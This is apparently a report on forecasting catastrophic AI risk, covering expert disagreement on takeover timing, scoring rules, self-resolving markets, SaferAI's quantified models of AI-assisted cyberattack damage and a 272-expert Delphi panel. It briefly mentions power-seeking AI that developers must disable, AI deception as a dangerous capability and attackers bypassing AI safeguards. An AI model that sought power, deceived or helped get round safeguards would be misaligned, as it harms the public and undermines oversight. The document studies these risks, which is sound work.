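The two groups disagreed surprisingly little about how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. Some of the dispute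 is therefore about timing, and forecasters' accuracy up to 2030 would provide little evidence about which of two dates four centuries apart is closer to the truth.

To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They used the interviews to write 75 questions with checkable answers. Eight forecasters, whom the study classes as superforecasters, then rated the questions by value of information, which depends on how far each answer would move a forecaster's estimate and how probable that answer is. A question about an event that would greatly change the estimate but almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value.

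The Brier penalty gives one simple way to calculate such a value. If a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, their expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and learning the true answer would remove all of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to 5.5%, and without it the estimate would fall to 0.5%. Learning whether the event happens lowers the expected penalty by the average squared change in the estimate, which is 0.000225. This is only 2.3% of the reduction from learning the true answer, even though the event would multiply the estimate by more than five.

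The best questions in the study had values of this size, although McCaslin and colleagues used their own measure.

| Question | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in one country of assets, votes, movement, internet access or housing | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
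| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interview method were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting websites. But there were only eight raters, and they had to judge small conditional probabilities quickly. The participants were also either worried experts or sceptical superforecasters, so the study cannot show whether differences between the two groups come from expertise, forecasting skill or existing views on AI.

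The most informative question is about large-scale deaths that have already happened. It is a good guide to extinction risk partly because such deaths resemble extinction, but its answer comes too late to protect the people who die.

### What a good short-run record says about severity

None of the results the institute reports from the 38 resolved questions measures deaths from an AI disaster. Forecasters who predicted MATH and MMLU scores well showed some understanding of how fast AI improves, which bears on when a catastrophe might become possible. Their accuracy on those questions does not show whether a catastrophe would kill 1 billion people or 7 billion.

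Superforecasters and AI experts may not disagree much about severity. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would end in extinction. This ratio is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, although the experts' probability of catastrophe is almost six times higher. So most of the difference in their ES comes from the probability of catastrophe. Both ratios could still be wrong, because the two groups may have reasoned from the same few scenarios. Among the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the ratio is about 5%.

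Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 do involve deaths. For example, both groups predicted about two public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then. But such a question counts events above a threshold, as a bank supervisor counts VaR breaches, so a pandemic that killed 20 million people would count the same as one that killed 10,000. A forecaster could answer these questions perfectly and still be far off on the size of the worst events.

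To build a record on severity, organisers would need to ask how large the losses were in many events of different sizes. For AI, they could begin with smaller harms, such as the cost of fraud or of cyberattacks that use AI, but skill on those questions may not carry over to catastrophes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that analysts have no clear reference class, or set of comparable past events, for extinction caused by AI, and that choosing one comes down to intuition. It is similarly difficult to decide which smaller harms are similar enough to an AI catastrophe.

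Reciprocal scoring can reward severity estimates immediately, but it may elicit the wrong quantity. In the first section's four-branch example, using the median death toll as the severity instead of the mean makes the ES about 160 times too low. If everyone on both teams answered with the median, the teams would predict each other perfectly and everyone would win the full prize, so the mistake would not be detectable from the scores.

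## Self-resolving markets: paying forecasters by what later forecasters say

Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used for dates after 2030, is one of more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews these methods and the experiments testing them.

Lehmann notes that an organiser often needs only some chance of learning the truth. If experts judge whether ten published studies would replicate, and a laboratory will repeat one of them at random, scoring the experts on that study gives them a reason to be honest about all ten. This does not work for human extinction, because the chance that anyone will be there to check depends on the answer. The organiser therefore has to base the payment on what other people say.

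### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a game in which two players see the same picture and earn points if they type the same label. The game produced large numbers of useful labels but gave players no reason to reveal unusual knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise the subspecies. Reciprocal scoring has a milder form of this problem.

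### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. The method uses each person's opinion to forecast what other people will say, then scores that forecast.

Suppose that 20% of the papers a journal receives are good, and that a reviewer likes 70% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. A reviewer who likes a paper should put the chance that another reviewer likes it at 43%, and one who dislikes it should put the chance at 24%. The editor asks each reviewer only whether to accept or reject the paper, converts the answer into a forecast of 43% or 24%, and scores that forecast against another reviewer's answer using the Brier penalty. A reviewer who likes the paper expects a penalty of 0.246 for answering "accept" and 0.282 for answering "reject". Under a scheme that paid for agreement, the same reviewer would answer "reject", because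 the other reviewer will probably reject the paper.

Honesty is the best choice only if the other reviewers are honest. If they all reject every paper, each gets a penalty of 0.059, less than the average of 0.202 when they all tell the truth. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version in 2014 with online workers who played repeatedly, and the workers soon settled on false answers that paid more. A comparison group on a fixed wage was more truthful. Lehmann adds that the workers only had to report a signal they were given, so the experiment could not show whether the payments would have made them work harder.

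In peer prediction, the editor has to know the 20%, 70% and 20% in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking people both what they think and what share of the others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of AI researchers say the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 5%, and the researchers' average prediction for that share was 20%. Each "yes" gets ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and each "no" gets ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so that those who hold a view expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is.

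Most experiments on the truth serum assure participants that honest answers will earn the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. In one study by Weaver and Prelec, people who actually had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. The assurance changed the answers, but the experiment does not show that the scoring would have done so without it.

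### How a self-resolving market works

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that collects and combines forecasts at the same time.

1. The organiser asks a yes-or-no question and sets a starting probability.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one.
3. After each forecast, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability α.
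4. Once the market closes, the last k forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else gets a payment that depends on how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them.

If the previous forecast was p, the forecaster's own was q and the final one was r, the payment is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This formula is based on cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty a forecast would get if the answer were "yes" with probability r. A forecaster's payment is the previous forecast's cross-entropy minus that of their own forecast. The final forecast is used in place of the truth because the last person has seen all the earlier forecasts and some evidence of their own.

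In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that the answer has a 20% chance of being "yes". Each then privately sees one piece of evidence. It looks worrying with probability 2/3 if the answer is "yes" and 1/3 if it is "no", so worrying evidence doubles the odds of "yes" and reassuring evidence halves them. Ana and Ben both see worrying evidence. Ana moves the forecast from 20% to 33%, and Ben moves it to 50%. The market closes after Chloe's forecast, and only she gets the flat fee (k = 1). The table shows the payments at $100 per unit.

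| | Forecast | Payment if Chloe's evidence is reassuring (final forecast 33%) | Payment if Chloe's evidence is worrying (final forecast 67%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 33% | $4.87 | $27.98 |
| Ben | 50% | −$5.66 | $17.44 |

Ben thinks the two cases are equally likely, so he expects $5.89. If he pretended his evidence was reassuring and said 20%, Chloe would believe him and end at 33% or 11%, and he would expect $2.83. If his evidence really were reassuring, he would expect $4.37 for saying so and $3.58 for pretending it was worrying. He therefore expects to earn more by reporting honestly, whichever evidence he has.

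This isn't always true, because a forecaster can influence the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50% and one forecaster's evidence justifies either 49% or 99%. The next and last forecaster has evidence that can change the odds by only 1%. If the first forecaster's evidence justifies 49% but they report 99%, the last forecaster believes them and ends at about 99%. At $100 per unit, the first forecaster earns about $64 more by lying than by telling the truth.

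The flat fee for the last k forecasters is meant to prevent this. Everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has at least k people after them, and the evidence of those people dilutes any lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a forecaster's own belief and the final forecast they expect is at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k,

whatever that forecaster reports. Here η is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence has under either answer, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence tends to look under the two answers. In the example, η is 1/3 and 1 − δ is 0.943, so keeping the gap below one percentage point takes 62 later forecasters. If the evidence looked worrying with probability 55% under "yes" and 45% under "no", it would take 461. The formula is cautious, since Ben's best choice was honesty with only Chloe after him. But the tournament had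 only about 30 AI experts.

Random closing keeps forecasters from knowing that they are near the end. A market that averages 100 forecasters has α = 1%. If k is 62, each forecaster in that market has a 46% chance of getting only the flat fee.

Forecasters could still agree on a meaningless answer. If everyone repeats the starting probability, no forecast improves on another, so all these payments are zero and honesty is more attractive. If they all switch to some other number, only the first to report it earns anything. In a variant that scores each forecast against one made a fixed even number of steps later, forecasters could alternate between 0 and 1 and receive infinite payments. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this alternating strategy by scoring everyone against the same final forecast.

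### Experts who disagree about AI catastrophe

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters have a common prior. Before seeing private evidence, they all give the same probability to "yes", and they agree on how likely each piece of evidence is under "yes" and under "no". Chloe could work out Ben's evidence from his forecast only because they had a common prior.

Experts on AI risk do not seem to have a common prior. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities once each knows what the others think. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on early indicators, the worried group and the sceptics were still about 20 percentage points apart after eight weeks. They may not have exchanged all their evidence, but a gap that large is hard to explain if they had a common prior.

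Without a common prior, forecasters can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose a worried expert believes 20%, the current forecast is 2%, and most of the remaining forecasters are sceptics who will keep it there. The expert would lose about $15 by reporting 20% and nothing by repeating 2%. If the organiser could observe the outcome and use the ordinary logarithmic score, the expert would expect to gain about $30 by reporting 20%. A sceptic among worried forecasters would likewise lose money by reporting an honest low probability.

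The result may also depend on whether the last forecaster is a worried expert or a sceptic. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls this person "extremely powerful". Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts. This would reduce the role of luck, but the average would still depend on how many worried experts and sceptics the organiser recruited.

The proof also assumes that the forecasters' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. Experts on AI catastrophe read many of the same papers and often reason from the same scenarios. Suppose ten people in the example have all read one worrying paper, and each believes that the others have separate evidence. Each doubles the odds, so the forecast rises from 20% to 99.6%, although the paper justifies only one doubling, to 33%.

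Forecasters must also be risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payment. Ben expects to gain $5.89 by being honest but might lose $5.66, so a cautious person in his position might repeat Ana's forecast, which guarantees zero. *Carroll Mechanisms* also calls it worrying to assume that traders do not care about the outcome and that their forecasts do not affect it. An AI expert who wants stricter laws may care much more about the published figure than about a few dollars, and a high figure could lead governments to reduce the risk.

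Two newer proposals try to relax some of these assumptions. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a play-money market in which experts share their evidence by chat. The market then resolves at random, with the final price as the probability of "yes". The experts need not know in advance what kinds of evidence the others hold, but they must still expect one another to trade as if the truth would decide the result. *Evidence Markets* (2026) would settle questions using evidence that participants submit. Somebody has to judge that evidence, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantees of peer prediction do not carry over cleanly when the same people both trade and judge.

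### Experiments and the missing anchor

An informed trader in an ordinary prediction market can ignore the crowd and wait for the outcome, but in a self-resolving market that trader can lose money if the crowd never comes to agree. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, compare self-resolving markets to Keynes's picture of the stock market as a beauty contest in which people guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. They argue that traders will still answer the question honestly, because its content is the only thing that all of them can be sure the others have noticed.

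They tested this with six people, who traded similarly whether the real answer or the market itself determined the payout, but they acknowledge that the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions. A later randomised trial, Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that the two kinds of market had practically the same average accuracy. Participants saw draws from an urn and traded play money on the share of black balls in it. Lehmann points out that very few of them passed a test of whether they understood the rules, so many may have thought they were in an ordinary market. In a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones, and on yes-or-no questions their forecasts were no better than chance.

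Lehmann calls a market that pays out its own closing price "a bubble without a fundamental value" and sees no reason to expect it to work except that people generally prefer to tell the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues offer another reason, since under their assumptions each forecaster's private evidence ties the price to the facts. The urn experiments were designed to come close to those assumptions. Everyone watches independent draws from the same urn, and nobody has strong views about urns beforehand. A market on AI catastrophe would have no shared source of independent evidence, and its forecasters would already have strong views.

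There is better evidence that such payments make people work harder. Baillon and colleagues asked participants which of two boxes of marbles was the right one and let them do an unpaid task to draw a marble from it. Participants did the task most often when they bet on the true answer, less often when their bets depended on other participants' answers, and least often when they earned a fixed wage. More effort led to more accurate answers. But Lehmann does not yet recommend any of these methods, partly because simply asking people works fairly well and a confusing payment rule can make their answers worse.

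### What the market could do for tail estimates

The market handles yes-or-no questions, so an organiser who wants a distribution of deaths has to split it into several of them. Three are enough for the four-branch example in the first section. The table shows how much each question contributes to the 99% expected shortfall (ES). It also shows what a forecaster would earn, at $100 per unit, for raising the market's forecast from half the right probability to the right one, if the final forecast were right.

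| Question | Right probability | Contribution to 99% ES | Payment for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will at least 1,000 people die? | 2% | 1,000 | 39 cents |
| Will at least 1 million people die? | 0.5% | 499,500 | 10 cents |
| Will 8 billion people die? | 0.01% | 79,990,000 | 0.2 cents |

More than 99% of the ES depends on the question that pays the least. The organiser could raise the rate for that question to $20,000 per unit, which would increase the payment to 39 cents. A self-resolving market has an advantage over ordinary scoring here because it pays the forecaster whether or not the disaster happens. But a higher rate also makes lying more profitable. At that rate, a forecaster who persuaded the others to move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would earn about $720.

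The number of later forecasters must also rise. In the three-person example, 62 later forecasters keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of a forecaster's own belief, but one percentage point is 100 times the probability of the 8 billion branch. Narrowing that margin to 1 in 100,000 would take 179 later forecasters, or 1,835 with the weaker evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues warn that tail probabilities may be hard to elicit when outcomes have a fat-tailed distribution, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. Atanasov and colleagues report an encouraging result from scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts. On low-probability events, this improved accuracy over simply asking for forecasts by about as much as the Brier score did. It is unclear whether this would hold for extinction, where people have much less experience to draw on.

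Even if every assumption held, the payments would reward forecasters for adding evidence to a starting belief that could itself be wrong. Suppose all the forecasters begin by giving the 8 billion branch a chance of 1 in 1 million when the right figure is 1 in 10,000, and their evidence is too weak to move the forecast much. They could all report honestly and collect their payments, and the market would close near 1 in 1 million. The ES would come out at about 1.3 million deaths instead of 80.5 million, and no one could detect the error from the payments.

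## A model of damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, filled in by experts

A self-resolving market produces a single probability, so someone who doubts it cannot find out which step of the forecasters' reasoning went wrong. Risk analysts often break an estimate into parts, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, so that people can dispute each part and test some of them. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has done this for cyberattacks, which are common enough to leave some data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models that estimate the yearly damage in dollars from attacks with and without help from AI.

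### Nine scenarios and four factors

Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs who trick small companies into paying false invoices to state hackers who black out part of a power grid or steal missile designs. All nine models use the same formula:

average yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack.

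SaferAI divides an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Because an attack succeeds only if every step does, SaferAI multiplies the probabilities of the steps to estimate the chance of success.

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people get into companies with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software. They copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The table gives SaferAI's estimates for a world without AI assistance. The last column shows the yearly damage when one factor is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their most likely values.

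| Factor | Low | Most likely | High | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Chance of success over nine steps | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% | $2 million to $680 million |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million | $45 million to $243 million |

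Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles of SaferAI's uncertainty, except in two rows. The success row combines the low values of all nine steps, or all the high ones, and the damage row adds the low or high values of its two parts. If the errors are independent, those combinations are much less likely than 1 in 20.

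Many of these inputs come from chains of assumptions. To get ten gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups and individuals attack with rented ransomware and that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack small companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw.

The factors also depend on each other. Sources record successful attacks much more often than failed ones, so SaferAI made one of its estimates of attempts per gang by dividing about 35 successes a year by an assumed 10% success rate, which gives 350. The 6.4% rate that the model ended up using would give about 550. SaferAI settled on 200 mainly because a gang of ten would struggle to manage more.

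The model passes one rough check against outside data. It implies that the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransom. Scaling that up to everyone assumed to be in the business gives about $600 million, compared with the $813 million in ransom payments that the company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. But ransom is only about a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is the cost of recovery, which comes from a survey of victims.

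### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI measures an AI system's capability by the hardest task it can solve on two benchmarks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Experts then estimate each factor, assuming attackers have unrestricted access to an AI that can solve a given task and all easier ones.

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

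This took too much time to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Many runs give a distribution of possible values for the average yearly damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

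### Uncertainty about an average and uncertainty about losses

The simulation's output describes what experts believe about average yearly damage. Readers could easily mistake its 99th percentile for a 99% value-at-risk (VaR), which is a percentile of actual damage. Actual damage varies from year to year even if everyone knows the average exactly.

The following invented example keeps the model's 128 expected successful attacks a year and average damage of $0.8 million per attack. In the middle column, every successful attack costs $0.8 million. In the right-hand column, an ordinary attack costs $0.4 million, but one attack in 128,000 spreads out of control and costs $51.2 billion, which happens about once in 1,000 years.

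| | Equal attacks | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly damage | $102 million | $102 million |
| 99th percentile of an expert's uncertainty, if the expert knows the average | $102 million | $102 million |
| 99% VaR of yearly damage | $124 million | $62 million |
| 99% expected shortfall (ES) of yearly damage | $127 million | $5.2 billion |

An expert who knows the average gives the same answer in both columns, although the ES differs by a factor of about 40. Conversely, someone who does not know whether the average is $10 million or $1 billion will give a very wide range even if damage hardly changes from year to year. More research can narrow that range but cannot make yearly losses less variable.

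The two kinds of percentile are close when damage consists of many attacks of similar size, as in the middle column, but they differ more when a few attacks account for much of the damage. The available figures suggest that this is at least somewhat true of ransomware. In one survey by the security company Sophos, the mean ransom demand to companies of this size was $1.7 million and the median was $0.33 million. Murray and colleagues used that ratio to convert a later survey's typical payment of $106,000 into a mean of about $550,000, so the severity in their model depends on how heavy the tail of ransom demands was in an earlier year.

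*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method behind the models. The method is meant to support claims about losses, such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". The paper also gives an example of a claim about an average, being 90% confident that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The cyber models support only claims about averages.

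Murray and colleagues write that their method elicits uncertainty around a mean, and that experts find it hard to judge the probability and size of extreme events by intuition. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, so they suggest modelling the extremes separately. They also say decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

A mean should include rare disasters. An expert in the right-hand column has to add $0.4 million to the damage of an ordinary attack to account for an event that nobody has seen. If they forget to, their estimate will look correct against the data from nearly every year.

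### Tails that grew with capability and tails that did not

The human and simulated experts disagreed most about quantities. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of total damage also rose much more with AI than the simulated experts' did, in some cases over ten times as much.

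The distributions also differed in shape. To compare them, Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the distance between its lower and upper quartiles. The tail of the human distribution grew heavier at each higher level of AI capability, which fits what the experts said about the difficulty of judging systems that nobody had yet seen. The simulated distributions showed no such pattern.

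The average of the human distribution lay above its upper quartile. In a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, this requires the 95th percentile to be at least nine times the median. Such an average depends heavily on values that the experts considered unlikely.

The simulated experts' upper limits sometimes moved in the wrong direction, falling as the AI became more capable. Their 95th percentile for the cost of recovering from an attack was $1.84 million with the AI systems of late 2025 and $1.53 million with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The lower end of the range rose, so the estimates became more concentrated.

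Narrowing the range of an estimate can lower its average even if the most likely value stays the same. SaferAI fits quantities to a PERT distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum and an average of (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. A curve from 0 to 68 gangs with a peak at 10 has about a 5% chance of exceeding 40 gangs, as in the table above, and its average is 18. If a simulated expert agreed that 10 was most likely but gave a range from 5 to 15, the average would be 10, which is 44% lower.

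Murray and colleagues think this happened in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, where AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but they had given narrower and more symmetric ranges than those for a world without AI. Human experts filled in only the ransomware scenario for small companies. The models of attacks on power grids, where a very large loss is most plausible, rely on the simulated experts, whose estimates showed no pattern in the tails.

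### Testing the model's parts

A sensitivity analysis of the model doesn't require data on outcomes. Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total damage changes when one factor is fixed, and found that all four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty. The analysis shows where more research would narrow the estimate. It cannot detect an error that the experts share, because a factor they are all confidently wrong about adds little uncertainty and so looks unimportant.

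It can show how much an assumption matters, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and calls the usual assumption of independent parameters rarely justified. The number of pairs that could be correlated grows from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. SaferAI partly addresses this by taking all the values in each simulated draw from the same expert and asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

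But an expert who underestimates hackers in general is probably too low on all nine steps. Suppose each step's probability could plausibly be 1.2 times the best guess. If the errors are independent and equally large, they partly cancel, and the chance of overall success could plausibly be about 1.7 times the best guess. If they all go the same way, it could be 5.2 times the best guess. The best guess is the same in both cases, so assuming independence affects the tail much more than the centre.

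Researchers can test some steps directly. They could randomly give half of a group of hackers access to an AI system and have both halves attack copies of a vulnerable network. In the ransomware model, the chance of getting in is 60% without AI, and the simulated experts' most likely value with a very capable AI was 77%. With about 115 attempts in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. A test of the yearly total, by contrast, might need centuries of data.

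Murray and colleagues would like to see such trials but point out that they are expensive, and that nobody can realistically run one on a state's best hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer. A trial also measures only existing AI systems, while the model is meant to cover future ones. Estimating the tail requires knowing how many criminals will attempt an attack and how much damage the worst one will do, but trials test only whether an attack succeeds.

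Comparing the total with real losses is a limited check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly harm then stays flat, it is easy to review the model. But Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of harm vary widely between sources, which makes backtesting difficult even where historical data exist.

Ransomware figures vary so much between sources and from year to year that a real doubling of damage because of AI could easily go unnoticed. Estimates of the average ransom that companies paid in 2024 and early 2025 ran from about $0.55 million to $2.73 million, depending on the source. In the Sophos survey, the average cost of recovery for the smallest companies rose from $0.16 million in 2023 to $1.2 million in 2024.

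The comparison also requires knowing how much damage there would have been without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without AI to become hard to find as attackers use AI in ways that leave no trace. They think that only trials with recruited participants may still measure the difference AI makes. SaferAI's models leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers can bypass AI systems' safeguards, so lower damage than predicted could mean that the experts were wrong or that the defences worked.

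### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

SaferAI gave all nine experts equal weight, but it checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Murray and colleagues note that the correlation does not measure accuracy, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

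Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to measure how well calibrated experts are. Experts answer the questions of interest along with about ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. They give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

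The calibration score is the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would have a record at least as far from these shares as the actual one. If ten true answers all fall inside an expert's ranges, five below the medians and five above, the score is about 0.55. If three fall below the ranges, three above, and the other four inside, two on each side of the medians, it is about 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

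Weights chosen this way are bound to do well on the questions that determined them. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies and found that the weighted combination beat equal weights on the seed questions in all but one. They then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. It did worse than equal weights on calibration alone, so its advantage came from much narrower ranges.

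The decision analyst Robert Clemen had tested an earlier set of Cooke's studies by leaving out one seed question at a time, and found no reliable advantage for weighting the experts. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because leaving out a question increases the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the test then scores the experts' combined answer to that same question.

Accepting slightly worse calibration for a narrower range may be reasonable for most decisions, but it is a bad choice for tail risk, where a range that is too narrow is the error people most need to avoid. Ten seed questions also provide little evidence about extreme percentiles. If experts gave a 99th percentile for each question as well, correct ones would have a 90% chance of no answers above them, and ones that were really only 95th percentiles would have a 60% chance.

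The calibration score, like a count of VaR breaches, does not depend on how far an answer lies above an expert's 95th percentile. Cooke's usual procedure fills in the tail by convention, extending the range of all the experts' percentiles by 10% at each end and spreading the top 5% of each expert's probability between their 95th percentile and the upper end. An ES calculated from the result would therefore depend on the analyst's choice of endpoint as well as on the experts' beliefs.

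For AI-assisted attacks, the seed questions could cover next year's ransom payments or the benchmark scores of the next AI systems. A good record on these would be a reason to trust an expert's estimates on similar questions, such as the number of gangs, but a weaker reason to trust their estimates of the damage done by AI systems far more capable than any so far. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate themselves against.

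### A panel of 272 experts on catastrophic harm

Researchers can also ask experts directly about catastrophes, without a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study that did this with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts considered 24 areas of AI risk, including cyberattacks and weapons, false information, unemployment and environmental harm. For each, they divided their probability among five levels of severity for the five years to late 2030. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

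In a business-as-usual scenario, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The probabilities for those 18 areas add up to at least 1.8 expected catastrophes in five years. If the areas were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in any of them would be at most 0.9^18, or about 15%.

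The expected number of catastrophes does not depend on the areas being independent, but the chance of having none does. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap, and that an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in two of them. If catastrophes in different areas overlapped as much as their probabilities allow, the chance of no catastrophe could be as high as 78.5%. Any catastrophe that did happen would then count in more than eight areas on average.

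The averages can also hide disagreement. An average of 10% could mean that everyone said 10%, or that one expert in six said 50% and the rest said 2%. If the same sixth of the panel gave 50% in all 18 areas, the experts' average probability of no catastrophe would be about 58%, even if the areas were independent. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could move an area across the 10% threshold.

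If no catastrophe has happened in the five years to 2031, the strength of the evidence against the panel will depend on how much the areas overlap. The evidence would favour a forecast that put the total chance of any catastrophe at 2% over the panel's by about 6.5 to 1 if the areas were independent, but by only 1.25 to 1 if they overlapped as much as possible. Even if the areas were independent, the panel's estimates would imply a 15% chance of no catastrophe, so they would not be rejected at the usual 5% level.

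The forecasts also assume business as usual, meaning that organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. They will probably add some by late 2030, including new legal duties, and the panel could then say that its forecast no longer applied. The study partly addresses this problem because the experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic mitigations. In that scenario they still gave a more than 10% chance of a catastrophe in each of five areas and more than 5% in each of the others. This implies at least 1.45 expected catastrophes and, if the areas are independent, at most a 22% chance of none. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore count against both sets of forecasts by similar amounts, unless governments had done much more than the panel considered pragmatic.

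Deciding whether a catastrophe has happened could be harder than counting the years. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If it cost $300 billion and AI were responsible for a tenth, the losses from AI would pass $100 billion in under four years, even if no single event stood out. Judges would have to decide whether that total counts and what share of it to attribute to AI. The two thresholds, $100 billion in losses and 1 million deaths, are also not equivalent. They would match only if a life were valued at $100,000, far below the values governments normally use.

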